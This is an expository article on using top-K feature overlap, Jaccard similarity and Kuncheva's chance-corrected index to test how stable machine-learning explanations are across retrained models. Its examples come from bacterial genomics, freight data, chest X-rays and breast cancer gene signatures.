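# Overlap of the top-K features across independently trained models as a test of explanation reliability

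## What the overlap ratio is and how to compute it

The top-K overlap ratio measures how much two explanations of a machine-learning model agree. Each explanation ranks the model's inputs by importance, and the ratio is the number of inputs that appear in both top-K lists, divided by K. Machine-learning researchers began using such measures in the early 2000s, and they soon spread to gene-expression studies, where laboratories may use a list of important genes to choose what to investigate next. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 variants, and the overlap ratio is among the simplest.

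A model here is a function fitted to data. It might predict from a bacterium's genes whether an antibiotic will kill it. Each gene is a feature, or input variable. Features can also be the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a spreadsheet. An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to the model's output. One of many ways to compute it is permutation importance, which shuffles a single feature's values and records how much the model's error grows. The model's top-K set is the K features with the highest attributions.

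Training usually involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Running the same code on the same data with a different seed produces a different model, often with almost the same accuracy. The Rashomon set, named after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains all models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's.

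People retrain a model to check its explanation because, unlike a prediction, an explanation can seldom be compared with a known correct answer. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) therefore treat stability as a prerequisite, because an explanation that changes a lot under small random changes to the data or the algorithm is unlikely to be right. If ten equally accurate models name ten different sets of genes, a biologist who trained only one of them would be studying genes that were picked because of the random seed. Across 100 repeats on each of a range of datasets, Gan and colleagues found no association between how well a method predicted and how stable its feature rankings were, so high accuracy is no substitute for checking stability.

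### One model, the training procedure, the phenomenon

It helps to decide what the explanation should describe before computing anything, because "these are the important genes" can mean different things.

An explanation can be a claim about one fitted model, and the standard for such a claim is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Faithfulness does not require stability across seeds, because two seeds can produce models that use different genes, and faithful explanations of those models should then differ.

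It can also be a claim about the training procedure, meaning what models trained this way tend to use. One model is not enough to support such a claim. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, distinguishes the two kinds of claim in its interface. To get importance for the procedure, the user passes in an untrained learner and a resampling scheme, and the package trains a new model in each round and aggregates the scores. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) cautions that when an analysis fits a single model on one part of the data, the results hold only for the model estimated on that fixed training set.

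An explanation can also be a claim about the phenomenon, such as the biology of resistance. The standard is then validity, meaning how well the explanation describes the part of the world the data come from.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, set out the relation between these in one line of algebra. Write f for the true function that generates the data, f̂ for a fitted model, and Ψ for an explanation method, so that Ψ(f̂) is the explanation of the model and Ψ(f) is what the same method would return if someone could apply it to the truth. Averaged over all the models that the training procedure might produce,

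E[(Ψ(f̂) − Ψ(f))²] = bias² + variance.

The variance is how much explanations differ between training runs, and the bias is the distance between the average explanation and the true one, Ψ(f). The overlap ratio is one way to summarise the variance across retrained models. It can't measure the bias, however many models one trains, because it compares the models' top-K lists with each other and not with Ψ(f), so the models can agree fully on a wrong list.

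Even the variance is only partly captured when only the seed changes. Golchian and Wright estimate it from models trained on different samples of the data, and runs on one fixed dataset leave out the variation that comes from sampling.

Their paper also has a small example of bias that a top-K list would miss. They took a table of red wines, used to predict quality from chemical measurements, deleted 40% of the entries and filled each gap with its column's average. Across 15 refitted models, the order of importance stayed roughly the same as with complete data, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, came out far too low.

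In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine the step from model to phenomenon. They use "reliability" to mean that the model's predictions match real outcomes, which differs from Gan and colleagues' usage. They argue that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not establish how the phenomenon is structured, because neither check uses that structure. The reliability check compares predictions with outcomes, and the faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model.

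Bacteria can inherit a harmless gene together with a gene that causes resistance. The harmless gene then predicts resistance well, so a model may use it, and a faithful explanation of that model will list it. Explanations of retrained models may keep listing it, even though removing the gene would leave the bacterium as resistant as before.

Oh and Jin allow a weaker use, in which the explanation suggests hypotheses that outside evidence then supports or refutes. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is more hopeful, and argues that methods that vary a feature only in ways consistent with the other features do connect to the phenomenon. On either view, that connection needs a separate argument. Overlap between retrained models is primarily evidence about the training procedure.

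### From two lists to one number

Let A and B be the top-K sets of two models. The overlap ratio is

r = |A ∩ B| / K,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of features in both sets. It runs from 0, when the sets share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. The order of features within the top K makes no difference to it, which sets it apart from rank correlation.

The same formula has several names. Genomics papers call it the percentage of overlapping genes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls it top-k similarity and applies it to pairs of separately trained neural networks. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls it feature agreement and uses it to compare two explanation methods applied to the same prediction of the same model. A ratio of 0.6 could therefore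 measure agreement between two methods on one model, or between two training seeds under one method, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Many papers report Jaccard similarity instead, which divides by the number of distinct features in the two sets together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

When both sets have K members, the two measures carry the same information. The union contains K + K features minus the ones that this sum counts twice, so |A ∪ B| = 2K − |A ∩ B|. Since |A ∩ B| = rK,

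J = rK / (2K − rK) = r / (2 − r).

The Jaccard index J converts back to the overlap ratio as r = 2J / (1 + J). J is lower than r except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Two lists that share half their members have r = 0.50 and J = 0.33, and two that share 80% have r = 0.80 and J = 0.67. A reader who mistakes J for the fraction of features in common will think the agreement is much worse than it is.

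With more than two models, the usual practice is to compute the measure for every pair and take the mean. M models make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 models make 10 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in M − 1 of them, so the standard deviation across pairs is a poor guide to how much the mean might change with a new set of models. Nogueira and colleagues derive confidence intervals that treat the M lists as the sample.

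They also prove a result that makes the pairwise mean easier to interpret. For each feature, let p be the fraction of the M lists that include it. Then the average number of features shared per pair equals

K − Σ [M / (M − 1)] p(1 − p),

with the sum running over all features. The term p(1 − p) is zero for a feature that every list includes or that no list includes, and largest for one that half of them include. So the pairwise overlap is K minus a penalty for indecision, feature by feature, and anyone who has the frequencies can compute the mean overlap without forming a single pair.

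The mean overlap ratio does not determine how often each feature appears across the lists. For example, four models with K = 6 can have a mean ratio of 0.33 in different ways. In one case, two features appear in all four lists and every other feature appears in only one, so each pair of models shares two features and has r = 0.33. In another, models 1 and 2 have identical lists, models 3 and 4 have identical lists, and the two groups share no features. Two of the six pairs then have r = 1 and four have r = 0, which also averages to 0.33. The first case is a small reliable core of features with noise around it, while the second looks like two separate solutions to the problem. The feature frequencies distinguish the two cases (1 and 0.25 in the first, 0.5 throughout in the second), which is a good reason to report them alongside the mean.

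Before computing the ratio, one must also choose whether to compare local or global lists. A local list ranks features for a single input, such as one patient or one genome, and a global list ranks them across a dataset. Apicella and colleagues compare local lists, but only for inputs where both models predict the same class. Gan and colleagues add up local scores over the training set and compare the resulting global lists. The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose one model relies on gene X for half the genomes and gene Y for the rest, and another model does the reverse. Their global top-2 sets are identical, but their local top-1 sets don't overlap on any genome.

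Papers also differ in how they rank features. Krishna and colleagues rank by the magnitude of the score, so the top K includes features that weigh heavily against the predicted class. The formula in Apicella and colleagues takes the highest signed scores, which would put those features at the bottom.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two lists drawn blindly from a small pool of features will share some members. To find out how many, hold A fixed and draw B at random: K features out of d, without replacement, every feature equally likely. Each member of A has a probability K/d of landing in B, and A has K members, so the expected number shared is K × K/d = K²/d. Dividing by K gives the chance level of the overlap ratio, K/d. The full distribution is the hypergeometric one, familiar from drawing coloured balls out of an urn. The probability of sharing exactly s features is

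P(s) = C(K, s) × C(d − K, K − s) / C(d, K),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

In 2007 Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, used this to build a corrected measure. Take the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, and divide by the largest possible overlap minus the expected overlap. In terms of r that is

(r − K/d) / (1 − K/d).

Kuncheva's index equals 1 for identical lists, averages 0 for random ones, and is negative when two lists share fewer features than expected by chance. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names Kuncheva's index and Jaccard as the most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists. Only Kuncheva's corrects for chance. The measure Nogueira and colleagues recommend reduces to Kuncheva's index for lists of fixed length.

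In a small example, two models use d = 20 features, K is 5, and their top-5 sets share three features.

- The overlap ratio is 3/5 = 0.60.
- The union has 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 features, so Jaccard is 3/7 = 0.43. The formula r/(2 − r) gives 0.60/1.40, the same value.
- The chance level is 5/20 = 0.25, which means 1.25 shared features on average.
- Kuncheva's index is (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47.

Two random lists of five features, drawn from the same 20, would share at least three features about once in 14 tries, so a 60% overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible second lists. Of these, 1,050 share exactly three features with the first list, 75 share four, and one shares all five, for a total of 1,126, or about 7%.

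Nogueira and colleagues offer a rough scale for the corrected index, borrowed from studies of how well doctors agree on diagnoses: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.75 is intermediate to good, and above 0.75 is excellent. These cut-offs are conventions and apply only to the corrected index. The restriction matters because different measures can give different values for the same pair of lists, as in the example above (0.60, 0.43 and 0.47).

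The correction is also limited because it assumes that every feature is equally likely to enter a list by accident, which is seldom true of real features. A gene that every genome carries has more opportunities to be ranked than a gene that appears in only a handful. A high index can therefore make uniform random selection an unlikely explanation for the overlap, but it doesn't rule out other uninteresting explanations, such as some features being more common than others.

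### How the choice of K changes the answer

Kuncheva's paper includes two made-up rankings of ten features:

- 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
- 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

She computes the index for K = 3 and gets 0.52. This table lists the index for every K from 1 to 9.

| K | Features shared | Overlap ratio | Chance level | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
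| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The overlap ratio ranges from 0 to 0.89 depending on K, even though the rankings stay the same. Most of the rise at large K is an artefact, because two lists that each include nearly every feature must share nearly all of them. At K = 9 the lists share 89% of their features, which is slightly less than expected by chance. Correcting for chance removes this artefact, but the result still depends on K. Someone who reported only K = 4 would call these rankings almost unrelated, while someone who reported only K = 5 would call them fairly stable.

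The number of shared features can drop from 5 to 4 because the list has a strict cutoff. Only the top five features count, even if the fifth and sixth have scores of 0.081 and 0.080. If training with another seed reverses their order, one replaces the other in the top-5 set and r falls from 1 to 0.8, although the models have barely changed. Each such swap lowers r by 1/K, so near-ties affect short lists most. If the fifth score had been 0.20 and the sixth 0.05, such a small change would not have altered the set. It helps to check the score gap at the cutoff before reading much into the loss of one or two features.

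Plotting the index against K is better than picking one value, because a single K can't show how agreement changes along the list. Kuncheva ran a feature-selection procedure ten times on a dataset of e-mails with 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies, and plotted the index this way. In the version with the more precise error estimates, all ten runs chose the same first feature, the frequency of the dollar sign. Agreement dipped right after that and rose again towards the end of the lists, where the runs agreed on which words were useless.

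Researchers set K as either a count or a percentage of the features. A count suits human readers. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they rely on, and they typically look at the top 5 to 10. But with a fixed count, the chance level depends on the number of features in the dataset. Apicella and colleagues use tabular datasets with between 21 and 617 features, and a top-10 list would have a chance level of 0.48 on the smallest and 0.016 on the largest. They instead set K at 5, 10, 20 and 25% of the features, which keeps the chance level roughly constant across datasets. The drawback is that 5% of 617 is about 31 features, while 5% of 21 is a single feature, and with one feature r can only be 0 or 1.

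### Five graph networks and a hospital bacterium

For example, in *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* (September 2026), Shaik and Sarmadi trained models to predict whether strains of *Acinetobacter baumannii* resist carbapenems, a family of last-line antibiotics. The bacterium causes dangerous infections in hospitals. They used 2,448 genomes, of which 633 were resistant. One model was a graph convolutional network, a neural network that takes a set of linked points as input. Each point represented a gene, and each link joined neighbouring genes along the DNA. The network classified 89.6% of held-out genomes correctly, averaged over five seeds.

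To test the explanations, they chose ten resistant genomes that the networks from all five seeds had classified correctly. They ran GNNExplainer, a method that scores how important each point in a graph is to a given prediction, on each genome with each network. For every genome they kept the 20 highest-scoring genes, and from these they built one top-50 list per seed. They capped each genome at 20 genes to keep very large graphs from dominating, and chose 50 for the lists because that was enough for the planned pathway analyses but still few enough to go through by hand.

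The mean Jaccard similarity over the ten pairs of seeds was 0.3198. This converts to an overlap ratio of r = 2 × 0.3198 / 1.3198 = 0.48, so a typical pair of lists had nearly half its genes in common. Shaik and Sarmadi report 24.20 shared genes per pair, which gives the same ratio (24.20/50 = 0.484).

Chance explains almost none of this overlap. The gene vocabulary had 5,606 entries, so the chance level is 50/5,606, or 0.009, and the expected overlap is less than half a gene. But the explainer can only pick genes that a genome contains, and the average graph had about 1,720. With this smaller pool, the expected overlap rises to about one and a half genes. Kuncheva's index is 0.48 with the larger pool and 0.47 with the smaller, both in the intermediate band of the scale above. The index measures the degree of agreement, not how unlikely that agreement is by chance. The toy example with three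 shared features out of five has about the same index, but chance alone would produce its overlap 7% of the time and would almost never produce 24 shared genes out of 50.

The frequencies are more informative than the mean. Nineteen genes appeared in all five lists, 24 in at least four, and 28 in at least three. The remaining counts follow from two totals. Five lists of 50 make 250 entries, and ten pairs with an average overlap of 24.20 make 242 shared genes, counted pair by pair. To fit both totals, 10 genes must appear in exactly two lists and 103 in exactly one. The five lists therefore contain 141 different genes, nearly three quarters of which appeared under only one seed. A reader with only one of the lists would have 19 genes that every seed reproduces and, on average, about 21 that no other seed does, with no way of telling them apart.

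Some features may appear in one top-K list but not another because of the explainer rather than the networks. GNNExplainer is random, so it can return different scores for the same model on different runs. Shaik and Sarmadi list both the starting weights and the explainer's randomness as sources of instability, and a comparison across seeds mixes the two. Running the explainer several times on one fixed network would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer alone.

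The study uses the same arithmetic to compare the top-50 lists for resistant and susceptible genomes, which had no genes in common under any seed. Shaik and Sarmadi take this as a sign that the network relies on class-specific patterns. The lack of overlap is weak evidence on its own, because two random draws of 50 from 5,606 genes share none about 64% of the time, but it is stronger evidence given that the resistant lists share 24 genes with each other. The most accurate model in the study, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), had a top-50 list that shared 11 genes with the graph network's, an overlap ratio of 0.22, so changing the kind of model changed the list considerably more than changing the seed did.

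Shaik and Sarmadi report a reproducible consensus subset of genes, alongside moderate dependence on the seed. They treat the ranked genes as a source of hypotheses, "not as validated causal biomarkers", and add that agreement between explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful or that the genes cause resistance. They call for laboratory tests of the genes they find most interesting, including one that may help build the cell's outer surface. Such a test could knock out the gene and measure whether the bacterium still survives the drug.

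## How the ratio differs from other stability measures

Researchers use "stability" for several tests, and one explanation can pass some and fail others. The tests differ in what changes between the two explanations and in how researchers compare them. The overlap ratio is only a method of comparison, and researchers use it with all the kinds of change described below.

Papers use the term "consistency" for different properties, so the name alone doesn't show what was measured. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses it for stable results from repeated evaluations, while *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) uses it for agreement between retrained models. *Unifying VXAI* reviewed 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Only two of the groups directly address consistency, compared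 with 18 for faithfulness.

### What changes between the two explanations

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and explainer | The explanation depends on details that barely affect the prediction |
| The explainer's random sampling | Model and input | The explainer took too few samples, so its scores are noisy |
| The explanation method | Model and input | The methods define importance differently, or one approximates it badly |
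| The trained model | Explainer and usually data | Training leaves open which features the model uses, or the explainer is noisy |

Most input tests add a small amount of random noise to an input, explain it again and measure how much the attributions change. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), for example, defines a score that equals 1 when the attributions stay the same and falls towards 0 as they drift. But if the noise changes the prediction, a faithful explanation may have to change too. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, therefore repeats the advice to check the model's output first. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes scores that measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's internal representation or output.

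Stability under small input changes is weak evidence that an explanation will stay the same after retraining. A network can give nearly the same explanation for an X-ray and a slightly noisy copy of it, even if a network trained from another seed relies on a different part of the lung.

A low overlap ratio can exaggerate instability, because it counts a small shift in position as a mismatch. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) compared the top 100 pixels of small images before and after a disturbance designed to shift the attributions. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the overlap ratio was near 0.4. It rose above 0.9 when a match with any of a pixel's eight neighbours also counted, so much of the apparent instability was a shift of about one pixel. However, the looser measure also produces more matches by chance. A hundred evenly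 spaced pixels and their neighbours would cover an entire 28-by-28 image, so any second list would match perfectly.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same predictions of the same models to see how much the method matters. Two of the six recur throughout this literature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input. SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when a feature joins various subsets of the other features. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had an overlap ratio of 0.95. On news sentences, with K = 11, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, K was 5. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average ratio of 0.71, so even a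 fairly high ratio is weak evidence of agreement.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. Every model predicted air for one shipment of test kits to Nigeria, but in most of them SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive score and LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP compares the actual quantity with those in a background sample, while LIME estimates the effect of a small increase. A quantity can raise the prediction relative to the sample even if a small increase would lower it.

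*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree on them, and makes the amount of disagreement adjustable. The explainers' agreement is then partly a product of the training, which makes it weaker evidence that any of them is faithful.

### How the two explanations are compared

Suppose a model ranks six features A, B, C, D, E and F, with scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.11, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04. A second model swaps C and D, giving A, B, D, C, E, F. A third reverses the top three, giving C, B, A, D, E, F. Each rank has the same score in all three models, so the top feature always gets 0.40.

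Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings. Write δ for the difference between a feature's two ranks and n for the number of features. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)).

With six features, the denominator is 210. The swap moves two features by one place each, so Σδ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The reversal moves two features by two places each, so Σδ² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

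| Measure | Ranks 3 and 4 swapped | Top three reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio, K = 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement, K = 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The reversal is more stable than the swap by overlap, but less stable by every other measure in the table. Which measure to prefer depends on how the list will be used. A laboratory that will test three genes in any order needs the same three genes to appear in the list, while a bank that must tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal needs the same feature to rank first.

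Krishna and colleagues define rank agreement as the fraction of the top K features that appear in the same position in both lists. Their sign agreement measure counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both models. If feature A counted for a loan in one model and against it in another, the overlap ratio would miss the difference. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 19 called the direction critical information and 18 said they consider the order of the top features carefully.

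Cosine similarity treats each list of scores as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The swap hardly affects it because C and D have almost equal scores, 0.11 and 0.10. This makes it useful alongside the overlap ratio, which drops by a third on the same near-tie. Cosine similarity assumes that a score means the same thing in both lists, so it is better suited to comparing retrained models than different explanation methods. All but one of the interviewed data scientists said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

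The freight models show the same reversal in real data. Balfaqih and Arief used 5,964 shipment records with 47 features. They trained each kind of model a hundred times, with a new seed and data split each time, and computed global SHAP rankings for the first twenty runs. They then compared the rankings across all 190 pairs of runs. Logistic regression was the most stable by Spearman correlation, at 0.92, while the two tree-based models averaged 0.76 to 0.79. The tree-based models were the most stable by Jaccard similarity of the top-5 sets, at 0.80 and 0.76, while a small neural network scored only 0.38. These Jaccard values correspond to overlap ratios of roughly 0.89, 0.86 and 0.55.

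Spearman correlation includes the many features that hardly matter. Their scores are all close to zero, so their order is mostly noise, yet the formula penalises a swap between ranks 40 and 41 as heavily as one between ranks 1 and 2. These features can also make agreement look too high. When Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's scores over the seeds and compared different kinds of model, the Spearman correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because all the models agreed on which features were unimportant. The mean top-5 Jaccard similarity was only 0.44.

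### Telling two models apart by their explanations

Watson and colleagues compare explanations without making top-K lists at all. They train two networks that differ only in the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off). They explain the same test images with both networks. Then they train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to guess which network each explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is

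S = 2 |M − 0.5|,

and the consistency C is 1 minus the average of S over all the pairs compared. If the classifier does no better than a coin toss, M = 0.5 and C = 1. If it is always right, C = 0.

The medical example used 77,483 chest X-rays with labels for oedema, a build-up of fluid. The networks all started from the same pretrained network and reached about 76% accuracy. Consistency was 0.33 for SHAP explanations and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. Under the formula, these scores mean that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time from SHAP and 92% from Integrated Gradients. Combining three networks into a voting ensemble raised SHAP consistency only to 0.34.

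Watson and colleagues contrast this with a support vector machine, an older kind of model, which had a consistency of 0.94. They take the gap as evidence that the randomness of neural-network training causes the low consistency. The support vector machine classified handwritten digits rather than X-rays, but single neural networks scored between 0 and 0.07 on the same digits, so the gap is even wider when both models do the same task. However, training a support vector machine has essentially one best solution, so a new seed leads to nearly the same model. We would therefore expect high consistency whether or not the model has found the right features.

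A consistency (C) of 0.33 does not mean that two networks have a third of their pixels in common. Suppose their scores are identical except at one corner pixel, which one network always scores 0.001 and the other 0. A classifier can learn to tell the networks apart using only that pixel, so C can fall to 0 even though the top-K lists match on every image.

The opposite can also happen. The earlier pair of models, which rely on genes X and Y for opposite halves of the genomes, have different top genes for every genome. But both models produce the same mixture of X-explanations and Y-explanations, and the classifier is given the explanations without the genomes they belong to. It therefore can't do better than chance, and C = 1.

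Separability has an advantage when the explainer is noisy. Fresh noise on every image makes it harder for the classifier to tell two networks apart, so it can't explain high separability. Noise that an explainer draws once per network, such as a shared background sample for SHAP, could explain it, because it shifts all of that network's explanations in the same way. But Integrated Gradients in its usual form needs no such sample, and its consistency was even lower. This supports Watson and colleagues' view that the difference lies in the networks.

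Standard quality scores for explanations are not good substitutes for retraining the model to measure consistency. Across the experiments, consistency had a correlation of −0.3 with the explanations' sensitivity to small input changes and 0.4 with infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to such changes.

### Noise from the explainer and noise from training

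An overlap ratio has no such protection against noise. A comparison across training seeds mixes the explainer's own randomness with real differences between models, as with GNNExplainer on the bacterial genomes.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured variation from the explainer separately from variation from model training. They ran SHAP with five different seeds on a fixed trained model, then fixed SHAP's seed and trained models with different seeds. SHAP fills in values for the features it leaves out from a background sample, here 100 rows of the training data, and each new seed draws a new sample. For one loan applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, two runs on the same model produced top-3 lists with no features in common. One list contained loan amount, loan duration and existing credits, and the other contained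 savings, current account and credit history. This was an extreme case, and the median applicant in the dataset had three features that made the top 3 in at least four of the five runs.

On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the top-3 set changed in 49% of comparisons between runs of the same transformer architecture (a type of neural network), and the top-ranked feature changed in 43%. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, the top-ranked feature changed in only 4% and 6% of comparisons.

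Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed on the two small datasets, and less on two datasets of about 45,000 records. Hwang and colleagues suggest that limited data lets the trained models vary more. So low overlap across seeds on a large dataset may come mostly from randomness in the explainer. Their design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the background sample, because SHAP also samples subsets of features, and their seeds did not always control that step.

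The distance between the full score vectors would not have shown any of this. Hwang and colleagues compared it with the distance expected from randomly allocated scores. The share of pairs above that reference rounded to 0% on every dataset in their main comparison. Small changes in closely spaced scores were enough to reorder the features.

When the background sample grew from 100 to 1,600 rows, the top-3 set of the borrower model changed in 19% of comparisons instead of 49%. A popular shortcut is to replace the sample with a few cluster centres, which makes repeated runs agree much better. But for a decision tree on the same data, 89% of the explanations computed this way had a different top-3 set from the one SHAP gave with the full training data as background, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The cluster centres made the explanations more consistent but less accurate, so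 someone who checked only the agreement between runs would have chosen the worse approximation.

Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, made a similar comparison with gene lists. Their networks used the activity of 19,241 genes to classify samples into 82 normal and cancerous tissue types, with median accuracy above 97%. They ran each explainer five times on one network, then once on each of five networks with slightly different training settings, and compared the top 100 genes.

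For most explainers, the overlap was low even when they were rerun on a single network. For convolutional networks, which arrange the genes in a grid like the pixels of an image, the overlap between models was lower still. For simpler networks with one hidden layer, the overlap was very low, and about the same within a model as between models. The low overlap between these simpler models was therefore little evidence that they used different genes, since rerunning the explainer on one model produced about as much disagreement.

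Some of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested only compute a gradient, which should be the same every time for a fixed network and input. The gradients varied because they left dropout on while computing the explanations, so each run used a network with a different random set of units missing. Their measure of reproducibility within a model therefore includes the effect of small random changes to the model. An analyst who turned dropout off would probably see much better agreement from these methods.

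Averaging reduced both kinds of noise. Repeating each explanation helped most explainers, with little further gain after 20 to 40 repeats. Averaging over several networks as well raised the top-100 overlap to more than 90% for most explainers on the simpler networks, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Part of the gain may come from reusing networks, because Zhao and colleagues drew each group in their simulations at random from the same pool of 60. Two groups of 20 would share about seven networks on average.

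An averaged list also describes the models as a group and may not describe any one of them. For the convolutional networks, the top 100 genes after averaging did not overlap with the lists from individual networks.

Explaining each retrained model twice takes little extra work and shows how much the explainer's own variation limits agreement. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) also explains every retrained model with both SHAP and LIME to separate the effects of the explanation method from those of training.

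### Deletion tests

The overlap ratio measures stability, so it cannot detect an explainer that ignores the model. For example, an explainer that always listed the columns in alphabetical order would have a ratio of 1 after every retraining. Detecting this failure requires a test of faithfulness, which checks the explanation against the model. A deletion test does this by replacing the top-ranked features with neutral values and measuring how much the model's output changes. It needs only one model.

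Balfaqih and Arief ran both tests on the same twenty replications. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their training averages moved the predicted probability of air freight by 18.3 percentage points on average and changed 22.5% of the predictions. Replacing five randomly chosen features moved it by 4.7 points and changed 5.2%. Replacing LIME's top five moved it by 16.3 points, nearly as much as replacing SHAP's.

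The result held for every kind of model. Deleting SHAP's top five features moved even the least affected model by 14.0 points, about twice as much as random deletion moved the most affected one. So the small neural network also passed the deletion test. Its top-5 lists varied between training runs, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.38, but each list identified features that mattered to the model it came from.

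Deletion can produce unrealistic inputs. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, mostly for the destination country. About one shipment in eight went to Nigeria, so the average value of that indicator is roughly 0.13, which no real shipment can have. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn from other shipments. The gap remained, at 19.3 points for SHAP and 5.9 for random features, although this version can give one shipment two destination countries.

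They conclude that the disagreement between models reflects real differences and not artefacts of the explanation procedure. The deletion test supports only part of that. Most of the 47 features hardly matter, so a list with three features that the model relies on and two included by chance would still easily beat five random ones. A more direct check would be to delete each model's top five from the other models too. If every model was affected most by deleting its own list, the lists would reflect real differences. If deleting another model's list had about the same effect, noise or near-ties could account for the low overlap.

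## Breast cancer gene lists: little overlap, similar predictions

Low overlap between lists of important features became a controversy in breast cancer research in the early 2000s. Surgery and radiotherapy cure many patients whose tumours are found early, but others also need chemotherapy, which harms healthy tissue. To tell these patients apart, researchers built prognostic signatures, sets of genes whose activity in the tumour predicts whether the cancer will spread. A group in Amsterdam published a signature of 70 genes in 2002, and a group in Rotterdam published one of 76 genes in 2005. The two lists share only one gene, cyclin E2, which is involved in cell division (Drier and Domany, 2011, *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same*).

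Chance could easily produce that much overlap. The Amsterdam group chose from about 5,000 candidates, and two random lists of 70 and 76 genes from that pool would share 70 × 76 / 5,000 = 1.1 genes on average. For the Rotterdam group's pool of 17,816, the average would be 0.3.

The two groups had also studied different patients, measured gene activity with different chips and used different statistics, any of which could have caused the mismatch. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) removed all of these differences in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* by applying one method to one dataset.

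### Many lists from one group of patients

They used the Amsterdam data, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes. Following the Amsterdam group's method, they correlated each gene's activity with whether the patient had stayed free of metastases for five years, and kept the 70 genes with the strongest correlations. This ranking involves no random seed, so the list can change only if the patients change.

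Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes in random subgroups of 77 patients. Any two subgroups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared an average of 33.7 genes, an overlap ratio of 0.48. When they then used bootstrapping, which draws patients with replacement so that some appear several times and others not at all, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes, or 0.17. The ratio expected by chance was 0.01.

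Even 0.17 is probably too high, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 96 patients, and a gene that happens to correlate with survival in those patients is more likely to make each list. Drier and Domany give a typical overlap of 2–3% for lists of about 100 genes chosen from about 10,000 using separate groups of about 100 patients.

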